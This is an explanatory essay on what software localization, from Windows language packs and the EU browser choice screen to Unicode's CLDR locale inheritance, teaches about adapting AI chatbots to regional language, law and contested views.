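# Lessons from software localization for AI models that behave differently by region

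## How software and AI models are adapted to a region

Localization means adapting a product to the language, law and customs of a place. Makers of software, maps, films and games have done it for decades. Most people notice the translation, but the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, also lists currency, keyboards, sorting order, icons that might offend, and differing legal requirements in its guide *Localization vs. Internationalization*. Engineers prepare for localization by building the product so that it can be adapted later without being rewritten, which is called internationalization. They work with locales, each of which is a language usually combined with a country or script. Software identifies each locale by a short code, such as en-US for American English, es-419 for Latin American Spanish or uz-Cyrl for Uzbek in Cyrillic letters.

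AI companies now face a similar task. People in many countries use the same chatbot, and their governments want it to fit local language, law and schooling. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, built around local curricula and teaching methods, and sets limits on what any such version may change. A program's regional differences are mostly in files that a person can open and edit, but much of a model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can find the part specific to one country by reading them.

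### One message in three locales

Suppose a shopping site tells a seller, "Your item had 1,023 views on April 3, 2023". The example comes from *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML) Part 9*, a standard published by the Unicode Consortium, which defines how computers represent the world's writing. Suppose the site also asks, below the message, whether the seller wants this report every week, with a button that reads "Yes".

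If a programmer writes English phrases directly into a website's code and inserts a view count and a date between them, the order will be wrong in Japanese, where the date comes before the number of views. Microsoft's *How to prepare for localization (HTML)*, written for Windows 8, gives a smaller example of the same problem. A phrase that puts the month before the day, as English does, is wrong in German, which puts the day first. Microsoft recommended numbering the gaps in the phrase so that a translator could swap them.

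Developers usually keep a program's text outside its code, in resource files that list each message's name and wording. Microsoft's *Externalize localizable resources* explains that if the wording stays in the code, every correction requires rebuilding and retesting the program. Each locale gets its own file. In Microsoft's naming scheme, the default might be AppResources.resx and the French version AppResources.fr-FR.resx. When the program runs, it looks for the most specific file first, then falls back to a more general one.

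Our message becomes a template along the lines of "Your item had {count} views on {date}". The site stores the count as plain digits and the date in a neutral form such as 2023-04-03, and turns both into French or Japanese only when it displays them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026) recommends this division as best practice. The results look like this:

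| | US English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Your item had 1,023 views on April 3, 2023 | Votre article a eu 1 023 vues le 3 avril 2023 | あなたのアイテムは 2023 年 4 月 3 日に 1,023 回閲覧されました。 |
| "Yes" as the answer to a question | Yes | Oui | はい |
| "Yes" to show that a setting is on | Yes | Activé | 有効 |

The button is hard to translate because English can use one "Yes" for both purposes, so a developer may make one entry and reuse it. Microsoft warns against this, using the Japanese pair in the table as its example, because a translator who gets a single entry has to pick a word that will be wrong somewhere. The developer should make two entries and attach a comment to each explaining where the word appears and what it refers to, since translators often see only the list of entries and not the screen.

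A template can be too rigid even if translators can reorder its placeholders. The Unicode Consortium's *Date/Time Patterns* gives an example from Catalan, where January 14 is "14 de gener" but April 14 is "14 d'abril", so a template with a fixed "de" is wrong for April. Counts also add work, since a message about likes and shares, each of which can be zero, one or more, takes nine separate English sentences in one Unicode Consortium example.

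### Dummy translations, past translations and term lists

Before paying any translator, a company can test whether the product is ready for one. Pseudo-localization means running the product with dummy translations that a program generates from the English. The button "Yes" might come out as "^Ýèš жж^". An English-speaking tester can still read it and use the product, and each distortion exposes a particular fault:

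- The accents and foreign letters show up fonts that cannot display them.
- The padding stands in for longer languages. Microsoft suggests adding 40 percent to English text, and notes that a real translation can occasionally run 200 or even 400 percent longer.
- The carets mark the ends. If the closing one is missing, the screen has cut the text off. If carets turn up in the middle of a sentence, the program has glued that sentence together from pieces.
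- Any text still in plain English is text that somebody left in the code.

Testing with a dummy translation takes little effort and finds many faults, but only engineering ones. It cannot show that the real Japanese translation uses the wrong word.

When Microsoft first used pseudo-localization on Windows, its engineers needed a locale code for the dummy language. They chose tk-TM, the real code for Turkmen in Turkmenistan, because Windows did not yet support it. The next release added support for Turkmen, which caused many bugs in build and testing systems that assumed tk-TM was fake. Microsoft's dummy locales now have codes beginning with "qps", from a range that the standard for language codes reserves for private use.

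A translation memory is a database that pairs each past source sentence with its translation, so that translators don't have to translate the same sentence twice. When new text arrives, the software looks for the same sentence or a similar one. Mozilla's *Using l10n resources while translating*, a guide for the volunteers who translate the Firefox browser, explains that similarity can be measured by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The software offers the old translation for reuse when the match is perfect and as a suggestion to edit when it is close, so translators don't have to start over after a small change to the English.

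Sentences that differ by only a few characters can have opposite meanings. "Turn sync on" and "Turn sync off", for example, are two edits apart. A human therefore has to check near matches, and some translation memories, according to Microsoft's *Globalization glossary*, also record the neighboring text and the file that a sentence came from. Mozilla (2017) stores every approved translation in the memory of Pontoon, its translation website, so a mistake that a reviewer misses can return later as a suggestion.

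Term lists fix the translation of individual terms and may add a definition, a part of speech and some context for each. Mozilla wants Firefox users to be able to search the help pages for a word they saw in a menu and find it, on both phones and desktop computers. Style guides cover what term lists can't, such as tone, units of measurement and names that translators should leave unchanged.

Software localization stores the text for each language in its own file. A manager can open the French file to check what French users see and correct one entry without changing the Japanese file.

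### Where a model's behavior can vary

A user whose relative has collapsed might ask a chatbot which number to call for an ambulance. The answer is 911 in the United States, 112 in Estonia and 119 in Japan. A developer can adapt the chatbot's answer to the region at five points in the system.

| Place | What the developer changes | How to undo it | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
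| System prompt | Instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Delete the text; new conversations start without it | Yes, though users often cannot see it |
| Retrieved documents | A collection from which a search program adds passages to the model's input | Remove the document and refresh the search index | Yes, but only a log shows which passage the model received |
| Output filter | A separate program that checks or blocks the model's answer | Switch the program off | Yes if it is a word list; no if it is itself a trained model |
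| Fine-tune | The model's weights, through further training on selected examples | Go back to saved weights; to drop one rule and keep the rest usually takes new training and testing | The examples, yes; the new weights, no |
| Separate model | The whole model | Move users back to the base version | No |

A system prompt is the easiest of these to write. One line does it: the user is in Japan, and the ambulance number is 119. But the model follows that line only because training taught it to follow such lines, so reading the prompt tells a person what the developer asked for and not what the model will do. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and a regional line that conflicts with a higher rule is supposed to lose. The company has also tied its own hands. In ChatGPT and its other direct products, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it will never use system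 messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. (The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.)

Retrieved documents are the closest thing a model has to a resource file. They are ordinary text stored outside the model, and a developer can keep one set per country. A school curriculum would suit this method well, although OpenAI has not stated whether the Estonian pilot uses it. A program displays the text in its resource file exactly as the translator wrote it, but a model rewrites the text it receives and may blend it with what it learned in training. If that training contained far more American text than Estonian, the model can still give 911 as the emergency number.

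Filters remove content more easily than they add it. A filter can block an answer that contains a forbidden phrase, but it can't correct a model that gives the emergency number as 911 instead of 119 unless someone foresaw the error and wrote a replacement rule. Filters do make it easier to tell users that something has been removed. OpenAI promises that when the law requires it to omit something in its consumer products, it will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. A program that blocks a passage can insert that notice at the same time. It is much less clear how to add a notice when a fine-tuned model has learned not to raise a subject, because nothing is removed.

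In fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with the desired answers, and a training program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights until those answers become more likely. Because the model is trained on examples rather than given a stated rule, unintended effects are hard to predict. Examples that tell Japanese speakers to dial 119 could teach the model that Japan's ambulance number is 119, or they could teach it to give 119 to anyone who writes in Japanese, including a tourist in Paris. Both lessons fit the examples equally well. According to OpenAI, one reason its models depart from its written rules is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in situations that training did not include. OpenAI adds that training can never cover every case and can teach unwanted behavior by accident.

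Some fine-tuning methods are easier to undo. They leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, which an engineer can remove immediately. These added weights are no easier to interpret than the original ones, and the engineer can only remove them all together.

A separate model is a fork, a version that somebody must maintain on its own, whether it began as a copy of the base version or was built from scratch. Later improvements to the base version do not reach it unless its owner repeats the work. OpenAI argues for adapting an existing model because only a small number of countries can develop a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

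Developers can combine these methods, but all of them depend on knowing where the user is. A user's language is a poor clue to their location. For example, the locale es-419 covers Spanish speakers across Latin America, who share many writing conventions but have different ambulance numbers depending on the country.

### Facts, laws and contested views

The ambulance number is an easy regional difference to handle because each country has a correct answer that a tester can look up, and hardly anyone minds that users in Tokyo and Tallinn get different replies. The main risk is that the answer goes out of date. Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro in 2023, and a model trained on older text may still quote prices there in kuna. The Unicode Consortium deals with this by numbering the versions of its locale data, since currencies, borders and official standards change.

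Legal restrictions are different because they concern what a company may publish, not what is true. Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust in public, and Thailand punishes insults to its king. A developer can usually identify the statute, where it applies and when it took effect, even if lawyers dispute its scope. The developer can therefore apply the restriction only in that country and tell users there about it.

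People disagree about contested views, such as who owns an island or whether a past ruler was a liberator, and the disagreement often follows national lines. There is no number to look up, and there may not be a law to obey. Under OpenAI's February 2026 policy, localization in its consumer products may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. (OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026.) The policy's intent is clear, but it is harder to apply than it sounds because people in two countries can read the same summary and each find it slanted toward the other. A dispute can also be both a legal matter and a contested one, as when a government makes one version of a map compulsory and its neighbor regards that map as a false claim.

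Real projects mix the three. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the government of the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the plan said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI published its policy on the same day, but the promise about facts covers what OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a version for a government's own use may fall outside it. The choice of method also matters, because if one round of training teaches the model both the speech rules and the political outlook, withdrawing only the outlook later probably means training the model again.

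## Windows: one program for every language, and a European exception that failed

Microsoft wrote the early versions of Windows for English speakers. Its programmers already kept menus and messages in resource files, but the rest of the code often relied on assumptions that hold only for some languages. A programmer might assume that text runs from left to right, which is wrong for Arabic and Hebrew, or that every character fits into one byte. A byte has only 256 possible values, and Chinese and Japanese have thousands of characters.

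### Three versions of the code

Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows engineer, describes Microsoft's old process in *A brief and also incomplete history of Windows localization* (2012). The developers finished the English version and sent it to the factory for copying, and only then gave the source code to the localization teams, who rewrote whatever failed in their own languages. Microsoft ended up with three forks of the code, known as Western, Middle East and Far East, and anyone who wanted Windows in Chinese had to buy the Far East version. Each fork had its own bugs, so a workaround that helped customers in Paris might do nothing in Tokyo. Once Microsoft began issuing patches, its engineers had to write and test a separate one for each fork.

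The German version of Windows shared its code with the other Western versions, including English. Before Windows 95, if the German team found a fault that appeared only in German, the English version had already shipped and nobody could change the shared code. For Windows 95, Microsoft therefore started the German translation while programmers were still working on the software. Chen remembers a menu where "Sort" had been translated as "Art", which means "kind" or "type" in German. A command-line tool asked users to type J or N, for ja or nein, but accepted only Y for yes.

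Early translation was expensive because Microsoft needed translators for the whole project, and programmers kept changing screens the translators had finished. Pseudo-localization later gave the company most of the benefit of early translation with less wasted work. A late code change in any language restarts the countdown to release and makes testers repeat their work. Microsoft accepted one such change in Windows 95, altering four bytes to remove the highlighting from a time zone map. Japanese buyers still waited until November 1995 for Windows 95, three months longer than Americans.

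*International Mobilization for Windows 95*, an article for outside developers, explains that a company could ship one program that worked on every language edition of Windows, as long as it could accept a larger file.

### The single worldwide binary

Microsoft's long-term aim for Windows was a single worldwide binary, meaning that computers in every country would run the same compiled program, with the translations in separate files. Unicode made this practical because it gives characters from most of the world's scripts their own numbers in one system, so the same program can handle an Arabic file name and a Japanese one.

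Microsoft's documents give different dates for when Windows became a single binary for every language. Rolfe's conference paper, *Unicode in Windows 2000*, already used the phrase for Windows 2000, whereas Microsoft's *Glossary for Understanding MUI* dates the single binary from Windows Vista, about seven years later. The dates seem to differ because the documents define the term differently. By 2000 the same source code could handle all the supported scripts, but Microsoft was still putting translated wording inside the program files and selling the results as separate editions.

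Microsoft's *Comparing Windows XP Professional Multilingual Options* (2001) explains how the company made those editions. A build lab compiled Windows in English. Localization teams extracted the text from the compiled files, translated and tested it, and returned it to the lab, which replaced the English with it. Apart from a few setup and startup files, the editions shared the same code. This was much better than Microsoft's earlier practice of recompiling core parts of Windows for each language, but it still produced 24 localized editions. A company with offices in Tokyo, Athens and Rome had to maintain three of them and wait for a separate service pack (a large bundle of fixes) for each.

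The alternative was to install English Windows in every office and add language packs with the translations that people there needed. When a program requested the text of a menu, Windows fetched it from the file for that user's language instead of from the English program file. Because the code was the same everywhere, one service pack covered all three offices. In Microsoft's press release *Windows 2000 Multilingual Capabilities Increase Efficiency And Lower TCO* (2000), an engineering director at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston complained of the high overhead of supporting many localized versions. Microsoft chose which customer to quote, but the complaint is plausible.

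At first the packs were late and incomplete. Windows 2000 went on sale on February 17, 2000, and the multilanguage version followed in April with 11 interface languages. *Microsoft releases multilanguage version of Windows 2000* (Bekker, 2000) reported that another 13, including Arabic, Hebrew, Polish and Russian, would not be available until mid-July. The packs also translated only about 90 percent of what users saw. Someone using Windows in Japanese still saw English in the Start menu because the setup program had created its entries as files and folders with English names.

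For Windows XP, Microsoft moved more of the text out of the system's core and settings database into resource files. It could then release a language pack within three days of the localized edition it was based on. The packs remained an add-on to certain English versions until Vista, which Microsoft built around them from the start, according to its *Evolution of MUI Support across Windows Versions*.

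Nobody seems to have published what this cost. In *A bit about the 'Single World Wide Binary'*, an account from inside Microsoft, Kaplan (2006) guessed that the total would make a finance chief want to fire whoever had failed to insist on a single binary from the start. Kaplan thought Windows was only approaching a single binary with Vista. The default font, for example, still depended on the language edition. Testers had to check other editions for each such exception, and the differences were hard to describe or document, so Kaplan suggested listing them.

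Giving one AI model a different system prompt in each country is similar to using language packs. The company can improve the model once for everybody, but it still has to test the improvement with every prompt, because a prompt can affect any answer. Fine-tuning a separate model for each country is closer to maintaining the three versions of Windows.

### A separate edition to satisfy a court of competition

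Language packs change only the wording, but European competition law required Microsoft to change what Windows contained. The European Commission ruled against Microsoft on March 24, 2004, the date given in its *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007). Among other things, it objected to Microsoft tying Windows Media Player to Windows, and ordered the company to offer a version of Windows without the player. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld that part of the ruling in September 2007.

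Microsoft obeyed the order by selling the new edition, Windows XP N, in Europe at the same price as the full one. Hardly anyone bought it, since the full edition had everything in XP N plus the player. Microsoft still makes N editions of later versions of Windows, though few people use them, and it offers the missing media components as a free download because some other programs need them.

### The browser choice screen

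The next European case concerned Microsoft's web browser, Internet Explorer, which came with every copy of Windows. Opera, a Norwegian company with a rival browser, complained to the European Commission in December 2007. About 90 percent of the world's PCs ran Windows, and a survey for the Commission in eight countries found that 51 percent of Windows users had never downloaded a browser. Microsoft made a set of promises without admitting that it had broken the law, and the Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) made them binding for five years.

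Microsoft's main promise was a screen asking users to choose a browser. Europeans would keep the same Windows as everyone else, with the screen added as a regional override for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It would offer up to 12 browsers, with the five most popular visible without scrolling. Microsoft had proposed alphabetical order, but rivals argued that this favored browsers in certain positions, so it agreed to shuffle the browsers each time the screen appeared.

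Microsoft delivered the screen through Windows Update, its online service for fixing and updating PCs. The update installed a small program that showed the screen the next time the user logged in if Internet Explorer was the default browser. The screen began appearing in March 2010, and by November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to *Antitrust* (2013), the European Commission press release that announced the fine.

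The Commission had consulted other companies before accepting the promises. Some of the 19 that replied complained that nobody would be monitoring Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to send a report after six months and then every December, with figures such as the number of users who had received the update. National Law Review's *Microsoft Internet Explorer saga* notes that the Commission in effect let Microsoft monitor itself. A few companies also wanted someone to test the screen before its general release. The Commission answered that extensive "market testing" had already taken place, but it used "market test" to mean the consultation with companies.

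### How the screen disappeared

Microsoft released Service Pack 1 for Windows 7 in late February 2011, and new PCs that came with it did not get the browser choice screen. Microsoft (2012) traced the fault to the "detection logic" that Windows Update uses to decide which PCs should receive an update. The rule for the choice screen had been correct in early 2010, but the team that maintained it did not realize that the service pack required a change. PCs with Windows XP, Vista or the original Windows 7 still received the screen.

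The lawyers had defined Windows 7 in the promises as "including Service Packs and Updates". The engineers' rule did not match that definition, and apparently nobody compared the two when the service pack came out. In December 2011 Microsoft sent the Commission its yearly report, believing that all the relevant PCs were getting the screen.

The Commission's press release confirms the figures that people usually quote. The failure lasted from May 2011 to July 2012, or about 14 months, affected 15 million users in the EU and led to a fine of 561 million euros on March 6, 2013. That is roughly 37 euros for each affected user. Other figures are also in circulation:

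- **Sixteen months.** The Commission's formal charges in October 2012 dated the failure from the service pack's release in February 2011, as SCL's *Browsergate* records. The press release about the fine starts in May and does not explain the change.
- **28 million PCs.** This was Microsoft's estimate in July 2012 of the PCs that it had missed. The Commission counted users who did not see the screen. Part of the gap may come from PCs where Internet Explorer was not the default browser, since these should have received the update but would not have displayed the screen.

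This was the first time the Commission had fined a company for breaking such promises. The law allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of a year's turnover, and the Commission counted Microsoft's cooperation in the company's favor. Microsoft (2013) took full responsibility and said it had strengthened its software development. It did not appeal, according to Engadget's *Microsoft hit with $730 million fine in Europe over browser choice 'non-compliance'* (2013).

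### The people who noticed

A user calling himself RichardD noticed the problem within five weeks. On March 28, 2011, he wrote on Microsoft's support site that he had installed the service pack but could not see the browser choice, first on an English PC with its region set to France and then on a French PC. He asked whether the service pack included the update, KB976002. Computerworld's *Microsoft ignored tip that it botched browser choice in Windows 7 SP1* (2012) reported that a support engineer had exchanged messages with him but never answered his last question.

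Mozilla had evidence too, although it published the figures only after the fault was discovered. Its top lawyer, Harvey Anderson, reported that average daily downloads of Firefox fell from about 54,000 to a low of 20,000 while the screen was missing, then recovered to about 50,000 after the repair. He put the total loss at up to 9 million downloads. CIO's *Microsoft browser ballot screw up cost Firefox 9M downloads* points out that Google's Chrome was also taking users from Firefox at the time, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the missing screen was to blame. The quick recovery is better evidence, because Chrome was still competing with Firefox after the repair.

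Microsoft learned of the fault only when the Commission passed on reports that some PCs were not showing the screen. Engineers had a fix ready for testing within one business day, on July 2, 2012, and began distributing it the next day. The company also hired outside lawyers to investigate and offered to show the screen for an extra 15 months. ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case* quotes Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, as telling reporters, "I trusted the company's reports were accurate". A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News saw a good case for making Microsoft appoint an outside monitor.

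### What would have caught it

Testers usually check a service pack by trying out what it contains and looking for things it has broken. The choice screen came later, from a separate service rather than the service pack, and only to PCs in Europe. A tester in the United States who saw no screen would have had no reason to worry. The fault also caused no crash or error message. The PC worked normally and opened Internet Explorer, as it would outside Europe.

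A chatbot can fail the same way. If a regional system prompt stops loading, users get the base version's answers, which are just as fluent, and see no sign that a rule is missing.

Microsoft could have found the missing screen early in 2011 with fairly simple checks:

| Check | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Set up a new PC with the service pack, choose France as the region, keep Internet Explorer as the default, run Windows Update and log in again | No choice screen |
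| Count the PCs that receive the update each day, separately for each version of Windows | Almost none with the service pack, and normal numbers for older versions |
| Send any support question that mentions KB976002 to the team responsible for the screen | RichardD's question, on March 28, 2011 |

The breakdown by version matters because the overall figures looked good. Microsoft estimated that about 90 percent of the PCs that should have had the screen received it, and a yearly total would not have made the missing 10 percent obvious. An automatic alarm could have compared the number of European PCs running each version with the number that had received the update.

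A team already maintained the choice screen's detection logic, but it did not know that the service pack affected its work. Someone should also have been responsible for keeping the promise to the Commission, with the power to delay a Windows release until a European test PC showed the screen. That person would have been the obvious one to sign the December report.

A better fallback might have prevented the fault. If a rule lists the versions of Windows that should receive an update, a new version gets nothing until somebody adds it. Microsoft could instead have sent the screen to every European PC running Windows XP or later, except for versions an engineer had excluded. The worst likely mistake would then have been an unnecessary screen, which a user can close.

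Microsoft released the next version, Windows 8, on October 26, 2012. Almunia told the company that it had to show the choice screen there too, and CIO reported that Microsoft had promised an update in time for the launch.

### Windows under the Digital Markets Act

Microsoft's promises expired in 2014, but European rules on browsers returned with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest technology platforms. The act has applied to Windows since March 2024, and users in the European Economic Area can now uninstall Edge, the browser that replaced Internet Explorer, among other changes. The act also requires choice screens on some phones, and Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that someone picks Firefox through one every ten seconds.

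Microsoft therefore has to decide again which PCs a European rule covers. It announced in November 2023 that Windows would use the region a person selects when first setting up the PC. Changing the region later in the settings menu doesn't change which rules apply, unless the person resets the PC. Someone who moves from Boston to Berlin with a laptop keeps the American behavior, and the same applies in reverse.

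Windows stores many of these differences in a text file called IntegratedServicesRegionPolicySet.json. An entry names a behavior, such as whether the user can uninstall Edge, gives the worldwide default, and lists the countries where the setting differs. An engineer can read the file to see what should happen in France, then set up a PC in Seattle with France as its region and check that the PC behaves that way.

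## The Unicode locale database: shared defaults and regional exceptions

Microsoft alone maintains the Windows list of regional exceptions. Most software companies share one database, the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), for date formats, currencies, sorting order and the names of countries and languages. The Unicode Consortium publishes it, and all major software systems use it, including every mobile phone, according to the consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026). That release, dated October 22, 2026, covers 100 languages thoroughly enough for a full user interface and another 85 less completely. It also changed the database's full name to Common Locale Data & Rules.

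### How contributors vote

A technical committee runs CLDR, and its chair and vice-chair both work at Google. Contributors propose values and vote on them through a website called the Survey Tool. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Process* sets out how much each vote counts. A contributor from a company that takes full part in the committee has 6 votes, one from another organization usually has 4, and a guest has 1. Each organization counts only once per item, with the weight of its highest-weighted voter, so ten employees of one company count no more than one.

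The value with the most votes wins. In well-established languages, however, it needs at least 8 votes for full approval, and a winner with fewer cannot replace a value approved in an earlier release. Suppose a guest thinks an approved Ukrainian name for some country is wrong, and persuades a contributor at Google. Together they have 7 votes, so the old name stays even if nobody defends it. If someone at Apple joins them, they have 13. Volunteers discussed this problem on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikipedia's bug tracker. They were guests, while the people with full votes on Ukrainian worked for companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft.

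The committee can overrule any vote, and it protects some items that would affect a lot of software if changed. For CLDR 49, the Unicode Consortium (2026) planned to accept new proposals until June 10 and then give contributors until June 29 to choose among them.

The Unicode Consortium never changes a version of its locale database after releasing it, so even a small correction gets a new version number. For example, it released versions 48.2.2 and 48.2.3 nine days apart in September 2026, each to match a new edition of the time zone database (Unicode Consortium, *CLDR 48 Release Note*, 2025). A company can therefore keep using an old version while it tests the next one.

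Developers who rely on shared defaults need to test their software when those defaults change. CLDR 46 removed many entries from its table of default languages because a program could work out the same answers from the entries that remained. One of the removed entries gave English as the default language of Britain. Welbourne (2024), in *Changes to likely subtags in CLDR v46*, reported maintaining code that looked for that entry directly, so the update could break it.

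### From Mexican Spanish to the root

CLDR doesn't store a full copy of the Spanish data for every Spanish-speaking country. Each locale holds only what differs from its parent. A program that needs an item looks in the user's own locale first, then in the parent, and so on up to the root, a generic locale that belongs to no language. It stops at the first entry it finds. For a user in Mexico, three lookups go like this:

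| Item | Mexican Spanish (es-MX) | Latin American Spanish (es-419) | Spanish (es) | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for the Mexican peso | $ | Not searched | Not searched | $ |
| Decimal separator | No entry | Point | Not searched | 12,345.67 |
| Name of the first month | No entry | No entry | enero | enero |

If Spanish had no entry either, the program would check the root. For sorting English text, programs use the root's general sorting order because it already suits English.

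The easiest way to find a locale's parent is to cut the last part off its code, so that en-US becomes en. But cutting MX from es-MX gives the wrong parent, es, which defaults to the Spanish of Spain, so the program skips Latin American Spanish. Spain writes decimals with a comma and separates thousands with a point, so a price of 12,345 pesos would appear as 12.345, which a Mexican reader could take for about twelve pesos.

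The code MX doesn't show that Mexico belongs to region 419, the United Nations number for Latin America and the Caribbean. The Unicode Consortium therefore wrote an explicit rule that makes es-419 the parent of Mexican, Argentine, Bolivian and other national forms of Spanish. Argentina uses the decimal comma, as Spain does, so its locale overrides the decimal point it would otherwise inherit from es-419.

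Cutting the end off a locale code to find its parent also fails when a language is written in two scripts. Serbian in Latin letters, sr-Latn, would inherit from sr, which is in Cyrillic, so a menu with a few untranslated items would mix the two alphabets. CLDR instead has such locales inherit directly from the root. Traditional Chinese likewise takes no text from simplified Chinese, but it does inherit the sorting rules, because they put no text on the screen.

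Some items in CLDR, such as the default currency, depend on the country alone. Someone who uses French in the United States gets French wording, with amounts in US dollars by default, even though CLDR has no locale for that combination.

### Choosing to inherit

A missing entry can mean that nobody has reviewed the item, or that somebody reviewed it and found the parent's value correct. CLDR contributors can record the second case by voting for the inherited value, and the working files then show the marker ↑↑↑. Contributors for Swiss German spelling did this for "Abchasisch", the German name of the Abkhaz language. The marker ∅∅∅ means that the locale should have no value even though its parent has one. A language with no set phrase for "two days ago" might need this marker.

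A Swiss user sees "Abchasisch" whether the entry is ↑↑↑ or missing, but the difference matters when somebody proposes a change. Under the Unicode Consortium's *Survey Tool Guide*, a vote to inherit is a vote to keep following the parent locale, even if its value later changes. An abstention carries no weight, so the next person to vote may decide the item. The Survey Tool also lists items whose inherited value has changed, so contributors can replace a value that no longer suits their country.

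The Consortium recommends voting to inherit only if the two locales have the same spelling conventions and "political relations". Argentina claims the Falkland Islands, for example, so its contributors may not want to accept in advance whatever name the parent locale uses for the islands.

The released files leave out the ↑↑↑ marker because programs behave the same way without it. So a developer who has only the released Swiss file can't tell whether a missing value was left out deliberately or overlooked.

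### Ukrainian and Russian

A program has to choose a language before it looks up any item. When an app lacks the language the user asked for, a separate CLDR table suggests a substitute that the user can probably read. The table suggests French for Breton, even though Breton is closer to Welsh, because a Breton speaker is more likely to understand French.

Russian used to be the fallback language for Ukrainian. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 46 Release Note* (2024) announced its removal without giving a reason. The change affects people only when an app has neither Ukrainian nor any of their other preferred languages. They now get the system's default language.

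Wikipedia's developers had dealt with the same question years earlier. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Do not show CentralNotice banners in Russian to Ukrainian users* (2015), an editor complained that many readers of the Ukrainian Wikipedia understood English and not Russian. The editor added that some did not want to communicate in Russian because of "the events" (Russia had annexed Crimea the year before).

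After community polls in 2014 and 2015, the developers changed the fallback for Ukrainian from Russian to English in late 2016 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Remove Russian fallback for Ukrainian language*). The Russian fallback had also let Ukrainian pages use Russian commands. Removing it would break any page that used one, so the developers added the commands back as aliases in about two dozen extensions. An editor then searched for pages that needed the aliases and found ten.

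The old fallback was based on an estimate that Ukrainians can read Russian, which was correct for many people. CLDR 48 still lists 46 percent of Ukraine's population as able to use Russian, according to a display of the data by Languages in FLOSS, a site about languages in free software. But people who can read Russian may not want their phones to switch to it. Removing the fallback also left another table unchanged, in which Russian is still labelled "de facto official" in Ukraine. The part of the CLDR standard that Loomis edited defines an official language as one that people can use for essentially all dealings with the central government. The label is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's 2019 language law, which requires officials to work in Ukrainian.

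The committee changed the default for Belarus in the opposite direction. In 2021 a user demanded that CLDR treat Russian, not Belarusian, as the country's main language. Conrad Nied, who took up the request four years later, used the 2019 census, in which 71 percent of people spoke Russian at home and 26 percent Belarusian. Critics pointed to another table in the same census, where more than half named Belarusian as their native tongue. In the Unicode Consortium's *Adjust Belarusian-speaking population for Belarus*, Nied defended the choice by arguing that CLDR should reflect common usage. Russian became the default for Belarus in CLDR 48. Both census tables were accurate, so the committee had to decide whether the default should be the language most people speak at home or the one most consider native.

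### A name for Macedonia

When Macedonia became independent from Yugoslavia in 1991, Greece objected to the name because northern Greece has a region called Macedonia. The United Nations used "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia" as a compromise. The CLDR committee left the dispute to the two governments and kept both names available in the meantime, with "Macedonia" as the English default and "Macedonia (FYROM)" as a variant. Each software company could choose between them. The governments agreed on "North Macedonia" in 2018, and CLDR made it the default after the change took effect in 2019.

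The Unicode Consortium's *Country/Region (Territory) Names* favors short, customary names and allows special forms for sensitive cases, such as "Falkland Islands (Islas Malvinas)". Taglialegne (2023, *Côte d'Ivoire*) asked how to name that country consistently. Mark Davis, the committee's chair, answered that the default should be the most customary name in each language, with the alternatives labeled explicitly.

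A software company can also avoid or alter these names. A contributor discussing the installer for Fedora, a version of Linux, noted that the installer's country list, taken from an international standard, included "Taiwan, Province of China". The contributor suggested instead using a tool based on CLDR, which uses "Taiwan". Google's browser project, Chromium, dropped "S.A.R.", for special administrative region, from the names of Hong Kong and Macau to save a little space, according to its *ICU update to 54*.

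### The same design for a chatbot

An AI company could organize its regional rules in the same way. Several countries forbid the publication of opinion polls just before an election. Suppose a company's lawyers decide that these bans also cover a chatbot's answers. The table needs one item, the period before a national vote in which the chatbot gives no poll results:

| Region | Entry | What users there get | Note kept with the entry |
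|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | No such period | Polls at any time | Applies wherever a region has no entry of its own |
| Italy | The last 15 days | No polls in that period | Override, with the Italian law and the lawyer responsible |
| France | The day before the vote and voting day | No polls on those days | Override, with the French law and the lawyer responsible |
| United States | ↑↑↑ | Polls at any time | A lawyer looked for a ban and found none |
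| Spain | Nothing | Polls at any time | None |

Users in the United States and Spain get the same answers, but the answers in Spain are wrong because Spanish law bans publishing polls in the last five days before an election. Testing the chatbot against the table would not reveal this, since the chatbot follows the table. The company can tell from the missing note that it still has to check Spain.

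The entries should be as small as CLDR's. Italy's entry changes only the number of days, so if the company improves its general rule on explaining a poll's margin of error, users in Italy get the improvement too. The company should look up this item by country, not by language, since an Italian speaker in Switzerland is not subject to Italy's ban. If it changes the base rule, it should alert the lawyer who approved the American entry, as the Survey Tool alerts its contributors.

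Unlike a program that reads the separator from CLDR to format a price, a model has no table to look up. The company has to put the Italian entry into the system prompt, along with today's date and the date of the election, or have an output filter check the table before the user sees an answer. If it fine-tunes the model on Italian examples instead, there is no entry to inherit from or override, and the model could apply the ban to Italian speakers in Switzerland, much as it could give the Japanese ambulance number to a tourist in Paris.

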